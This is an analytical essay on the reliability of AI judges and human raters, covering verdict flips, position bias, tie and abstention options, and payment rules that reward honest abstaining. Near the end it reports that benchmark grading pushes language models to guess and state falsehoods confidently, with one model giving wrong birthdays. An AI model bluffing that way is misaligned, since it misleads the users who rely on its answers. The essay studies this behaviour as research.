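A researcher can ask an AI judge the same question fifty times with no memory carried over between runs. The researcher can also swap the order of two answers, or add or remove an "Unknown" option, to see whether the verdict changes. People are harder to test this way because they remember their earlier answers and may not like admitting that they don't know. In experiments, AI judges often pick a winner with little basis, but they also abstain on some questions they could have answered.

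### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of answers. Both models are old by current standards. The pairs covered ten kinds of task, from coding to ethics, and Yagubyan chose them to be close. Each model compared every pair 50 times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

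The main measure was the *flip rate*, the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one:

flip rate = 1 − (number of runs with the most common verdict) / 50

The flip rate averaged 13.6%. When a judge switches between two verdicts on a pair at that rate, two runs disagree nearly a quarter of the time, because either run can give the less common verdict. But few pairs were close to the average. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. One judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on 8 of the 29 pairs, and the other did so on 10. Each judge had eight pairs with flip rates above 20%, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning.

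Yagubyan divides the pairs into easy ones, with an average flip rate of 2.9%, and hard ones, with an average of 23.6%. But Yagubyan defined hard pairs as those with a flip rate of 10% or more, so these figures can't show that difficulty causes flips. The experiment also had no record of which answer was better, so it can't show whether a judge that gives the same verdict 50 times is correct.

The judges gave the two answers in each pair similar scores. Both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, and the typical gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons create winners where the judge sees no real difference. That may be true of some pairs, but a scale on which nearly everything gets 9 or 10 leaves little room to show a difference, and a judge that scores two answers the same might still be able to tell which is better.

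Yagubyan attributes this to forced choice, but let the judges answer "tie" and did not run a version without that option. At least one judge used it. GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56% on one reasoning task, which is impossible with only two verdicts, since one of them always gets at least half the runs. So some of the instability is switching between a tie and a winner, which is milder than reversing a verdict. The experiment shows that offering a tie doesn't stop a judge from giving arbitrary verdicts, but it can't show how much worse the verdicts would be without that option.

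Developers can make verdicts more stable by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, flip rates fell from about 14% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This doesn't make the verdicts better informed. A judge that leans 55 to 45 toward one answer will usually return that answer every time at temperature 0, so the closeness of the pair can't be seen in the log. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still changed the usual verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs.

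Repeating the comparison is more informative, though it takes more model calls. On average, 11 runs were enough for a 95% chance of matching the most common verdict across all 50 runs. On the hard pairs, even 50 runs were not enough. Repetition also shows only this judge's usual verdict with this wording, and it doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share.

### Position bias

One such lean is *position bias*, a preference for the answer in a particular place, like the donkey vote for the top name on an Australian ballot. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored answer A, which the paper describes as the first shown, on 21 of the 29 questions (72%).

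That figure probably measures something other than the effect of answer order. Yagubyan shuffled the order, and GPT-4o-mini had written answer A in every pair, so the judge may have preferred its own model's writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The test at temperature 0 supports this explanation. If Yagubyan shuffled the order there too, any verdict that depended on order would have flipped in about four runs out of ten. The average flip rate was 2.8%, so at most about two of the 29 questions could have had such verdicts.

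Other studies give better evidence of position bias. *DIAL* (2026) reviews studies in which verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. The size of the effect varied with the judge, the task and how close the answers were. Developers therefore often have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show how the two orders separate preference from position. Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the judge picks A divided by the chance that it picks B:

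log-odds with A first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds with A second = 2θ − 2β

Here θ is the strength of the judge's preference for A, and β is its bias toward the first place. Adding the two lines cancels β, and subtracting them cancels θ. A developer who tests only one order gets a single sum and can't tell how much of it is bias.

Suppose a judge picks A over B 80% of the time when A comes first, but only 40% of the time when A comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average is 0.49, so without position bias the judge would pick A 62% of the time. Half their difference is 0.90, so if the two answers were equally good, the judge would pick whichever came first 71% of the time.

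The same bias can decide a close comparison but has little effect when one answer is clearly better. If the judge would pick A 95% of the time on merit, putting A first raises this to 98%, and putting it second lowers it to 89%. The model treats the bias as constant, which is a simplification because *DIAL* describes it as varying.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a knockout tournament to choose the best of eight candidate solutions to a problem. Several AI judges compare two solutions at a time, in both orders, each judging one aspect, such as logical soundness. They may answer "no preference", because the researchers expected forced choices between equally right or equally wrong solutions to add noise. But if a judge's verdicts in the two orders conflict, the system picks one of the solutions at random instead of recording "no preference".

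Assigning a self-contradictory vote to a random side puts back some of the noise. Suppose two judges favor the better solution, one favors the worse, and a fourth contradicts itself. If the fourth vote counts as an abstention, the better solution wins. If it goes to a random side, it creates a tie half the time, and a coin toss settles the tie, so the better solution wins only 75% of the time. The tournament still did best in 14 of 15 tests against other ways of choosing a solution, so the extra noise was evidently tolerable. Those tests don't isolate the effect of the "no preference" option.

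Swapping the order of two answers doesn't remove a judge's bias toward long or neatly formatted ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that comparisons alone can't separate this bias from a judgment of quality. If the longer answer wins in both orders, it may be better, or the judge may favor length. To find out, the developer needs outside information, such as expert labels, or an assumption about how good the answers are.

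### What a single forced answer leaves out

Even an unbiased judge will sometimes find two answers equally good, and a forced-choice form hides how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues prove that no amount of forced-choice data can reveal it. If the judge breaks ties in favor of A with probability a, then:

share recorded for A = (share that prefer A) + a × (share of ties)

Suppose a judge that cannot abstain picks A in 60% of runs. It may prefer A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, or it may prefer A in 20%, see a tie in the other 80%, and break ties evenly. Both cases produce the same split, so more runs would measure the 60% more precisely but would not show which case is true.

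The problem also affects how developers choose an AI judge, because they usually pick the one that agrees most often with forced answers collected from people. Guerdan and colleagues asked whether this method selects the right judge. They distinguish a forced answer from a *response set*, which contains every option a rater considers reasonable. In the ibuprofen example, the teacher's response set contains both A and B.

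Their model of how a response set becomes a forced answer has two steps:

O = F(Eθ)

θ is the share of raters who hold each response set, meaning the set of options they find reasonable. E describes slips of attention, and F describes which option raters pick when they find more than one reasonable. O is the resulting distribution of forced answers. A developer normally sees only O, and many combinations of θ and F produce the same O.

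Suppose 100 people have to say whether a joke is toxic, and those who find both answers reasonable always choose "no". A developer compares them with two AI judges, each run 100 times. Judge X has the same response sets as the people but chooses "yes" when it finds both answers reasonable. Judge Y finds only one answer reasonable in each run.

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Forced "yes" | "Yes" is reasonable |
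|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 60% |
| Judge X | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Judge Y | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20% | 20% |

When everyone is forced to answer, judge Y matches the people perfectly and judge X looks far too strict. But if the developer wants to block any joke that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, X correctly blocks this joke and Y lets it through. The usual method picks the wrong judge because X and the people have the same doubts but choose opposite answers when forced to decide.

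The researchers tested this on existing sets of human ratings for properties such as relevance, fluency and toxicity. They ran each model ten times per item on both a forced-choice form and one that allowed several answers. The models differed widely in how they resolved doubt. When a model labelled a summary "not fluent", it would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time for some models and as much as 53% for others.

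*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the study, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen the usual way, by their agreement with forced human answers, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, although on one task the usual method found the best judge. On the fluency task, a common measure of agreement favored GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs.

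These losses depend on how often people would have accepted a second option. The existing datasets held only forced human answers, so the researchers had to assume this rate and tried a range of values taken from the models. The best forced-choice measures did nearly as well as response sets until the rate reached about 20% to 30%. The rate is probably below that level for clear questions but may not be for questions about taste or offense. A developer can check by collecting both forced choices and response sets on a small sample. In the experiments, about 100 items with both were enough to recover most of the loss.

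The study is evidence against forcing raters to choose, but it doesn't show that an "unsure" button would help. A rater who marks both options as reasonable gives the developer more information than one who abstains or is forced to choose.

### Adding "Unknown" to true/false questions

Only one of these experiments directly compares the same models with and without an option to abstain, and it makes abstention look worse. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked models whether a conclusion was true or false given some facts. They used 500 logic questions from each of two collections, FLD and FOLIO, with half the conclusions true and half false. Then they added a third option, "Unknown".

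| Model | FLD accuracy without and with "Unknown" | FLD answers of "Unknown" | FOLIO accuracy without and with "Unknown" | FOLIO answers of "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4%, 53.0% | 42.4% | 87.0%, 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9%, 23.2% | 69.4% | 84.2%, 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5%, 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.0%, 79.2% | 15.4% |

When Ling and colleagues added an "Unknown" option, on average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and 34.5% of answers became "Unknown". When the researchers asked the declined questions again without that option, the models got about 66% right. The researchers call this pattern *abstention inflation* and argue that the option itself causes it, since the models could have answered.

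That is only partly right. All 500 questions in each set had a definite answer, so the accuracy figure counts every "Unknown" as a mistake. A model that knows a third of the answers and tosses a coin for the rest would also score about 66%. The models declined about 35 of every 100 questions and could have answered about 23 of those correctly, but coin tosses would have got 17 or 18 right.

The models also tended to decline the questions they found hardest. When they could choose "Unknown", their answers were right about 91% of the time, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. They chose "Unknown" more often as the proofs got longer, although they sometimes did so on more than 20% of questions that needed only one to three steps. Their abstentions therefore removed many weak answers along with some good ones. When forced, the models answered the questions they would have declined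 with 66% accuracy, which is clearly better than no answer for a developer who needs every question answered. A developer who needs clean labels may reasonably prefer to lose those answers, since a third of them would be wrong.

In a further test, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words nearly as often as "Unknown", within 6.2 percentage points. One wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." The researchers take this as a sign that models imitate abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. But the remark also suggests a simpler explanation, that a model given "true", "false" and a meaningless third word can infer that the third is probably meant for uncertainty and use it as it would use "Unknown".

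More importantly, "Unknown" has two meanings in these questions. In their original form, both collections include conclusions that the facts neither prove nor disprove, for which "Unknown" is the correct answer. A model's "Unknown" may therefore mean that it couldn't find the proof or that no proof exists. When the researchers asked which, 94.6% to 100% of the models' replies were that the question had no answer. Models' explanations of their own answers are weak evidence, but if these are accurate, most of the abstentions were confident mistakes. A rating form with one button for both "equally good" and "cannot judge" would risk the same confusion.

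The effect was very small on multiple-choice questions. On four sets of four-option questions covering science, medicine, general knowledge and logic, the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 4.2 points. Relabeling "true", "false" and "Unknown" as A, B and C changed little, so the lettering of the options does not explain the difference.

Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast either. GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% right on the four-option logic questions and 61.9% on FLD. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 34% of the answers on the first set and 24% on the second. That difference is small, yet it chose "Unknown" 5.6% of the time on the first and 69.4% on the second. This is probably because an exam question with four options implies that one of them is right, while an FLD question leaves open whether the facts settle it. So how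 often a judge abstains on one kind of question is a poor guide to what it knows, or to how often it will abstain on another.

Repeating the question doesn't help much either. When the researchers ran the declined questions three more times, the models chose "Unknown" every time on 66% of them, compared with the 8% expected if the runs were independent draws. Moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list changed its share by at most 4.1 points. Because abstention is this consistent, a panel made of many runs of the same model would abstain on nearly the same items.

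Ling and colleagues trace the habit to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. They suggest that the training examples don't let the model distinguish abstaining because a question has no answer from abstaining because it is hard. In the Gemma 4 family, tuning made the small models abstain much more but made little difference in the two largest. Models also make the opposite mistake. On AbstentionBench, a 2025 test that Ling and colleagues cite, reasoning models often failed to abstain on unanswerable questions.

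The experiment used reasoning questions with known answers. A judge that compares two chatbot answers has a different task, because neither answer has to be "true" and a tie can be the correct verdict. So the experiment shows that an extra option can change a model's answers a great deal, but not that it would lower an AI judge's accuracy by 20 points.

### Ties that hide a real difference

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 to pick the best one. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and about two thirds of the comparisons between answers ended in a tie, compared with 16% for the reference scores that came with the data. Because the system had to choose at random among tied answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would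 have brought over random choice.

Equal scores are a kind of unrecorded abstention. Landesberg tested whether GPT-5 had preferences that its equal scores didn't show by having it compare 7,000 pairs directly and answer A, B or "tie". In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's own scores had tied but the reference scores had not. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of those 3,662 pairs, and its picks agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% on the smallest differences to 94.1% on the largest.

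This weakens the inference Yagubyan draws from small score gaps. Equal scores may mean only that the judge rounds its scores, and a direct comparison can reveal a preference that is right far more often than chance. But GPT-5 is a much stronger judge than the two Yagubyan tested, and the 78.5% measures agreement with reference scores that Landesberg assumes are accurate. Direct comparison also did not always help when the task was to choose the best of four answers instead of two.

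Landesberg's figures also suggest that GPT-5 called too few ties. Its scores tied on about 4,190 of the 7,000 pairs. The reference scores showed a preference on 3,662 of these and tied on the other 520 or so. But when GPT-5 compared responses directly, it called only about 270 ties in all, and about 80 of those were among the 3,662 pairs with a reference preference. Even if the other 190 or so were all among the 520 pairs where both sets of scores tied, GPT-5 picked a winner on at least 60% of those pairs. Its readiness to decide recovered many real preferences, but it also produced verdicts with no apparent basis.

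A developer can try to correct this by telling the judge when to call a tie. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested such instructions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. They studied judges' tendency to favor answers with citations and source labels, even when these add nothing. Their five sets of instructions ranged from simply asking for a preference to requiring a tie when only presentation differed.

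The stricter instructions worked on pairs with the same content, where the judges stopped rewarding citations and called ties. Zhao and colleagues also built 100 pairs with a moderate difference in quality. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but one gave the full chain of evidence and the other, which had citations, omitted or weakened a step. Two people who checked the pairs agreed that the fuller answer was better in 91 of them.

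GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the fuller answer every time under the plain request. When the instructions put correctness first, Claude's rate fell to 71.5% and DeepSeek's to 79%, and the rest of their verdicts were ties. Counted by pair, Claude called ties on 42 of the 100, and people had also called a tie on only about 5 of those. Under the strictest rule, the judges chose the fuller answer 2% to 15% of the time.

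The researchers distinguish a *calibrated* tie, which reflects a difference too small for people to agree on, from a *resolution-destroying* tie, which hides a difference that people can see. A developer who tests a judge only on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer would miss resolution-destroying ties, because the judges still chose the correct answer in such pairs at least 93% of the time.

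It is debatable whether the judges were at fault. Both answers in the moderate pairs were correct, so a judge that puts correctness first has a reason to call them equal. The judges could also still tell the answers apart when Zhao and colleagues tried a two-step procedure. The judge first rewrote both answers without citations, noting what evidence each contained, and then compared the rewritten versions. It chose the fuller answer in 97% to 100% of cases. The procedure cost more than five times as much as a single comparison, and the first step may have done part of the judging by listing missing evidence, but the result still suggests that the wording of the instructions caused most of the ties.

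### Useful and arbitrary verdicts

The size of the true difference matters most. GPT-5.5's verdicts under the plain request show how a bias gives way as the difference grows:

| Difference between the answers | How often GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| Slight, in favor of the other answer | 50.5% |
| Moderate, in favor of the other answer | 0% |

People who checked the slight differences mostly called them ties. When quality doesn't decide a comparison, something else does, so verdicts on such pairs aren't random. Here the citations decided it, and a reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to favor citations. For pairs this close, a tie option protects the data from a shared bias, provided that the judge uses it.

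A judge given the option to abstain may not use it, and whether it does depends largely on the form. Judges chose this third option in about a third of answers to the logic questions, in 4% of GPT-5's comparisons, and in anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the answers on the moderate pairs, depending on the instructions. A developer therefore can't treat a judge's abstentions as a measure of its uncertainty without checking what that judge uses the option for on that form. It helps to state which differences should count. For example, "Prefer the answer with more complete evidence, and ignore how it displays its sources" lets the judge count a difference in evidence that "judge only correctness" excludes.

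Judges also differ in ways that model strength doesn't fully explain. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for wordy answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones. Larger models also made fewer needless abstentions in the Gemma 4 tests. Yet on pairs with the same content, GPT-5.5 favored citations more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50.9%) or DeepSeek V4-Flash (47.2%) did. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, and the older results aren't a safe basis for predicting how those models would behave.

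A developer can test a new judge on pairs of answers whose true difference in quality is known. Equal pairs, which are easy to make by adding citations or filler to a copy of an answer, test whether the judge picks winners without a reason. Pairs in which one answer is missing a step test whether it calls ties too readily. Running both kinds of pair in both answer orders, with and without a tie option, would show whether the option removes arbitrary verdicts or useful ones.

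## How rewards and penalties set the rate of abstention

A rater who earns money for right answers and loses nothing for wrong ones has no financial reason to press "unsure". If wrong answers lose money, the rater does better to abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the expected gain. How often raters abstain therefore depends partly on the pay rule. The same incentives apply to AI judges, which receive points in training instead of money.

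### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and abstaining costs s points. A rater whose answer has a chance p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering and −s from abstaining. Answering is better when

p > (k − s) / (1 + k)

A rater maximizes their expected score by answering when their confidence is above a certain threshold and abstaining when it is below. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the threshold is 75%, because at that confidence the expected gain from answering equals the expected loss. If abstaining loses 1 point instead, the threshold falls to 50%. When a question has two possible answers, the more likely one is always at least 50% likely to be right, so no rater gains by abstaining.

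The table applies the formula to a rater whose confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100% and is always accurate.

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Cost of abstaining (s) | Threshold | Items skipped | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 88% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% | 80% | 95% |

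Penalizing abstention has the same effect as reducing the penalty for errors. Deducting 1 point for an abstention and 3 for an error produces the same behavior as deducting nothing for an abstention and 1 for an error. In general, an abstention penalty of s is equivalent to cutting the error penalty from k to (k − s)/(1 + s). A platform that starts ranking raters by how many items they complete therefore effectively reduces the penalty for mistakes, even if its rules on mistakes stay the same.

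The more options a question has, the larger the penalty needed to stop people abstaining. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so if a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, the penalty for abstaining must reach 2 points before everyone answers. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Answering was therefore better than abstaining, on average, when a student's chance of being right was above 20%. A blind guess had a 20% chance, so a student who could rule out even one option was better off guessing.

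C. K. Chow derived the same threshold for pattern-recognition machines in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Such a machine can reject a case, usually by passing it to a person, instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, the machine should reject a case when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds

(cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of being wrong − cost of being right)

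If the loss is −1 for a right answer, k for a wrong one and s for a rejection, Chow's rejection threshold is (1 + s)/(1 + k), which is one minus the threshold above. Chow also showed that, if the machine's probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of cases.

Unlike a machine, which applies whatever threshold its designer chooses, a rater is likely to apply the one that earns her the most. The designer therefore has to work out the right threshold and then set the pay to match. If a wrong label does $10 of damage and an expert review costs $1.50, raters should pass on any item on which they are less than 85% sure. If abstaining earns and loses nothing, the penalty for a wrong answer should then be 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 times the reward for a right one. The threshold should be much lower when many people judge each item. In the earlier example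 of a large panel whose confident members are right 70% of the time, a vote helps if it is right more than about 60% of the time, so the penalty should be only 1.5 times the reward.

### Double or nothing

Online labor platforms generally let clients pay workers but not fine them, so a client can punish a mistake only by withholding money. Shah and Zhou (2016), in *Double or Nothing*, propose a bonus that depends on gold questions hidden among the rest. In their example, the bonus starts at 10 cents and there are three gold questions. Each right answer to a gold question doubles the bonus, a skipped one leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. The largest possible bonus is 80 cents.

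Suppose the three gold questions ask for the breed of a dog, and a worker is 90%, 60% and 40% sure of her answers. Answering a question multiplies her expected bonus by twice her confidence, so by 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8. If she answers the first two and skips the third, she can expect 10 × 1.8 × 1.2 = 21.6 cents. She can expect 17.3 cents if she answers all three, and 18 cents if she answers only the first. She doesn't know which questions are gold, so she does best to answer every question when she is more than 50% sure and skip it when she is less sure than that.

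To set the confidence threshold for answering at T, the payment rule multiplies the bonus by 1/T for each right answer. Doubling the bonus sets T at 50%, which would never lead anyone to skip a yes-or-no question. When Shah and Zhou asked workers whether photos showed the Golden Gate Bridge, they raised the bonus by half for each right answer, which sets T at 67%.

Many other payment rules also make honest skipping the best policy. Shah and Zhou narrow them down with a condition they call "no free lunch", under which a worker who gets every gold question she attempts wrong receives only the minimum payment. They prove that only one of these rules satisfies the condition, even though it seems mild, since even a worker who guesses by tossing a coin will usually get some answers right.

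The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly T. She must earn the same on average whether she answers or skips, so

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

This must hold for each gold question, whatever happened on the others. Suppose there are two gold questions and the minimum payment is zero. A worwho gets the first wrong and skips the second earns nothing, because her only attempt failed, so the right-hand side for the second question is zero. Pay can't be negative, so both payments on the left must also be zero. One mistake therefore loses her the whole bonus, even if she gets the second question right. For a worker who makes no mistakes, "pay if wrong" is zero, so each right answer must multiply her pay by 1/T. The client's maximum payment then fixes the starting amount, which fully determines the payment rule.

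In 2013, Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including naming dog breeds, matching flags to continents and transcribing blurry text. They compared three versions of each task, with 35 workers per version, for a total of 945 completed tasks. The first version had no skip option and paid a fixed amount for each correct answer to a gold question. The second had an "I'm not sure" option and the multiplying bonus. The third also asked workers how sure they were.

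Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was usually the same or lower. Skipping also leaves fewer answers per question, so Shah and Zhou compared majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The votes were usually more accurate with the skip option, often with half as many errors or fewer.

The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from the bonus, because no group had a skip option with ordinary pay. In the laboratory elections, many uninformed people abstained without any reward, so the option alone probably helped. Shah and Zhou call their results preliminary. They doubt that people who spend a few minutes on a task fully understand the pay rule, and they don't expect moderate changes in the amounts to matter much.

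In the version of the bridge task that recorded confidence, an answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50% if right and reduced it to zero if wrong. An answer marked "moderately sure" raised it by 40% if right and halved it if wrong. Under these terms, workers do best to answer only when they are more than 56% confident and to choose "absolutely sure" above 83%. More confident answers were right more often, so a designer can use the ratings to give doubtful votes less weight.

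### Paying for agreement with the majority

Gold questions cost money, since somebody has to establish the answers. Ding and Zhou suggest a simpler rule in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*. Choosing "unsure" pays T, a label that matches the crowd's combined verdict pays 1, and any other label pays nothing. If the crowd is always right, a worker with confidence p expects to earn p by answering, so she should answer when p exceeds T.

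The rule pays raters for predicting the majority's choice, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that the shorter of two answers is better, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the majority will choose the longer one. With T at 75%, she expects to earn 0.20 for her honest label, 0.75 for "unsure" and 0.80 for choosing the longer answer. Someone who knows nothing about the subject, but knows that other raters like long answers, also earns most by choosing the longer one, so the rule rewards the kind of shared habit that does most harm to a verdict.

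The threshold shifts even if everyone is honest. Suppose the majority is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the rater's. A rater who is 75% sure of her answer will match the majority only 70% of the time, so she should choose "unsure". She should answer only if she is at least 81% sure. If the majority is right only 75% of the time, even a rater who is certain gains nothing by answering.

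Some more elaborate schemes also ask raters to predict one another's responses. Shah and Zhou point out that schemes without gold questions often give weaker guarantees. For example, honesty may be a rater's best strategy only if everyone else is honest too.

### When raters don't behave as the theory assumes

The theory assumes that raters try to earn as much as possible on average, know how likely they are to be right, and have already done the work, but any of these assumptions can be false.

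Many people would rather have a certain 40 cents than a 60% chance of 80, although the gamble is worth 48 cents on average. Under the doubling rule, a worker who values money by its square root, a common model of caution, answers only when she is more than 71% sure, instead of 50%. Shah and Zhou show how to correct for this if the client knows how cautious workers are. To bring this worker's threshold back to 50%, the bonus would have to quadruple with each right answer, starting at 1.25 cents to keep the maximum at 80. But under that rule, a risk-neutral worker would answer whenever she was more than 25% sure, so no single bonus rule suits both workers.

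Shah and Zhou don't expect caution to matter much, because people who do dozens of small tasks a day can count on good and bad luck averaging out. Luck is less likely to average out when tasks are long and bonuses are large. A careful worker who attempts seven gold questions, with a 95% chance of getting each one right, loses the whole bonus 30% of the time.

Overconfidence is harder to correct with money. If a rater believes she is right 80% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, she will answer under a 75% threshold, and her answers will be less accurate than the designer expects. The payment rule gives her a reason to act on her beliefs but can't correct them. In one set of simulations, Shah and Zhou let workers' true accuracy differ at random from their confidence, typically by about 10 percentage points, and the skip option still helped. Those errors went in both directions,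 whereas overconfident raters all overestimate their accuracy. A designer who finds overconfidence on gold questions can raise the threshold or tell raters how often they were right.

Some workers may skip everything. The next table shows average pay under two rules, for questions with two options, a 75% threshold and a maximum of 80 cents. The additive rule divides the 80 cents equally among the gold questions and pays the full share for a right answer, three quarters of it for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. The honest worker's confidence is again spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

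| Worker | Additive rule | Multiplying bonus, 3 gold questions | Multiplying bonus, 7 gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 40 cents | 10 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Skips every question | 60 cents | 34 cents | 11 cents |
| Answers and skips honestly | 65 cents | 43 cents | 19 cents |

Under the additive rule, a worker who reads everything earns only 8% more than one who skips everything. Ding and Zhou's rule has the same weakness when the majority is reliable, since it also pays 75% of the full rate for pressing "unsure". Under the multiplying bonus, the honest worker earns 27% more than the one who skips everything when there are three gold questions, and 75% more when there are seven. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule that rewards honest skipping pays so little to those who always skip or guess. But adding gold questions also lowers the honest worker's pay, so the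 client would need to raise the maximum.

Penalizing abstention would deter lazy skipping, but it would also push conscientious raters to guess when they are unsure. It makes more sense to check separately that raters have done the reading, for example by having them copy out a relevant sentence before they can choose "cannot judge", as suggested earlier.

### Gold questions for matters of preference

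Shah and Zhou restrict their rule to questions with exactly one right answer, and comparisons between chatbot answers often have none. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose giving annotators base pay, plus a bonus if they do well enough on pairs where nearly everyone prefers the same answer. To find these pairs, an existing reward model estimates how likely people are to prefer each answer, the designer picks the pairs with the most lopsided estimates, and experts remove any doubtful ones. The researchers checked the model's predictions on the tenth of pairs it was most certain about, and in most of the six datasets they examined, more than 90% of those predictions matched the human label.

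The researchers compared such questions with a common attention check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". They recruited 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, and divided them into those who got every check right and those who missed at least one. They then compared the two groups' accuracy on the other questions. The gap was wider with the realistic gold questions, so these were better at identifying careful annotators. An instruction to pick the first option is easy to spot, even for someone who isn't reading the answers. The experiment shows that gold questions can detect careless work, but it does not show that paying a bonus for them makes people more careful.

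A bonus with a pass mark also has a theoretical weakness. If there are many gold questions, a diligent annotator is almost certain to pass and can put in less effort until passing becomes less certain. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by most of the same team, compares this bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality, and calculates how far each falls short of an ideal contract in which the company can observe quality directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay. By these formulas, going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the shortfall to about 42% of its former size for the bonus and to 25% for steadily rising pay.

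This result doesn't contradict Shah and Zhou's preference for an all-or-nothing bonus, because the two theories address different problems. Shah and Zhou take workers' knowledge as given and want workers to reveal how sure they are. The models of preference annotation are about effort, and their annotators can't abstain.

The two ideas would be hard to combine. Gold questions about preferences have to be clear-cut, but raters mostly want to abstain on close pairs. A rater who notices that a pair is close can infer that it probably isn't gold, so neither a guess nor an "unsure" will affect her pay. The designer could add gold questions whose right response is "unsure" or "tie", such as a pair of answers that differ only in punctuation or a question that nobody could settle from the information given. Raters would then have a financial reason to use those options, at least on pairs that resemble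 the gold ones.

For other pairs, *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes paying annotators for consistency with their own earlier choices, but an annotator who always chose "unsure" would pass that check too.

### Why tests teach models to guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". In the formula, both k and s are zero, so the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date would score about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" would score zero.

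The researchers prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever a model believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained errors. Four of the ten used language models as graders, which could sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct.

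They propose stating the penalty in the question itself. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because it loses 3 points for a mistake and scores zero for "I don't know". For a confidence target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which comes from setting s = 0 in the threshold formula and solving for k. Stating the target lets the same model guess freely on one test and abstain on another. It also lets evaluators check whether the model adjusts its behavior as the penalty changes.

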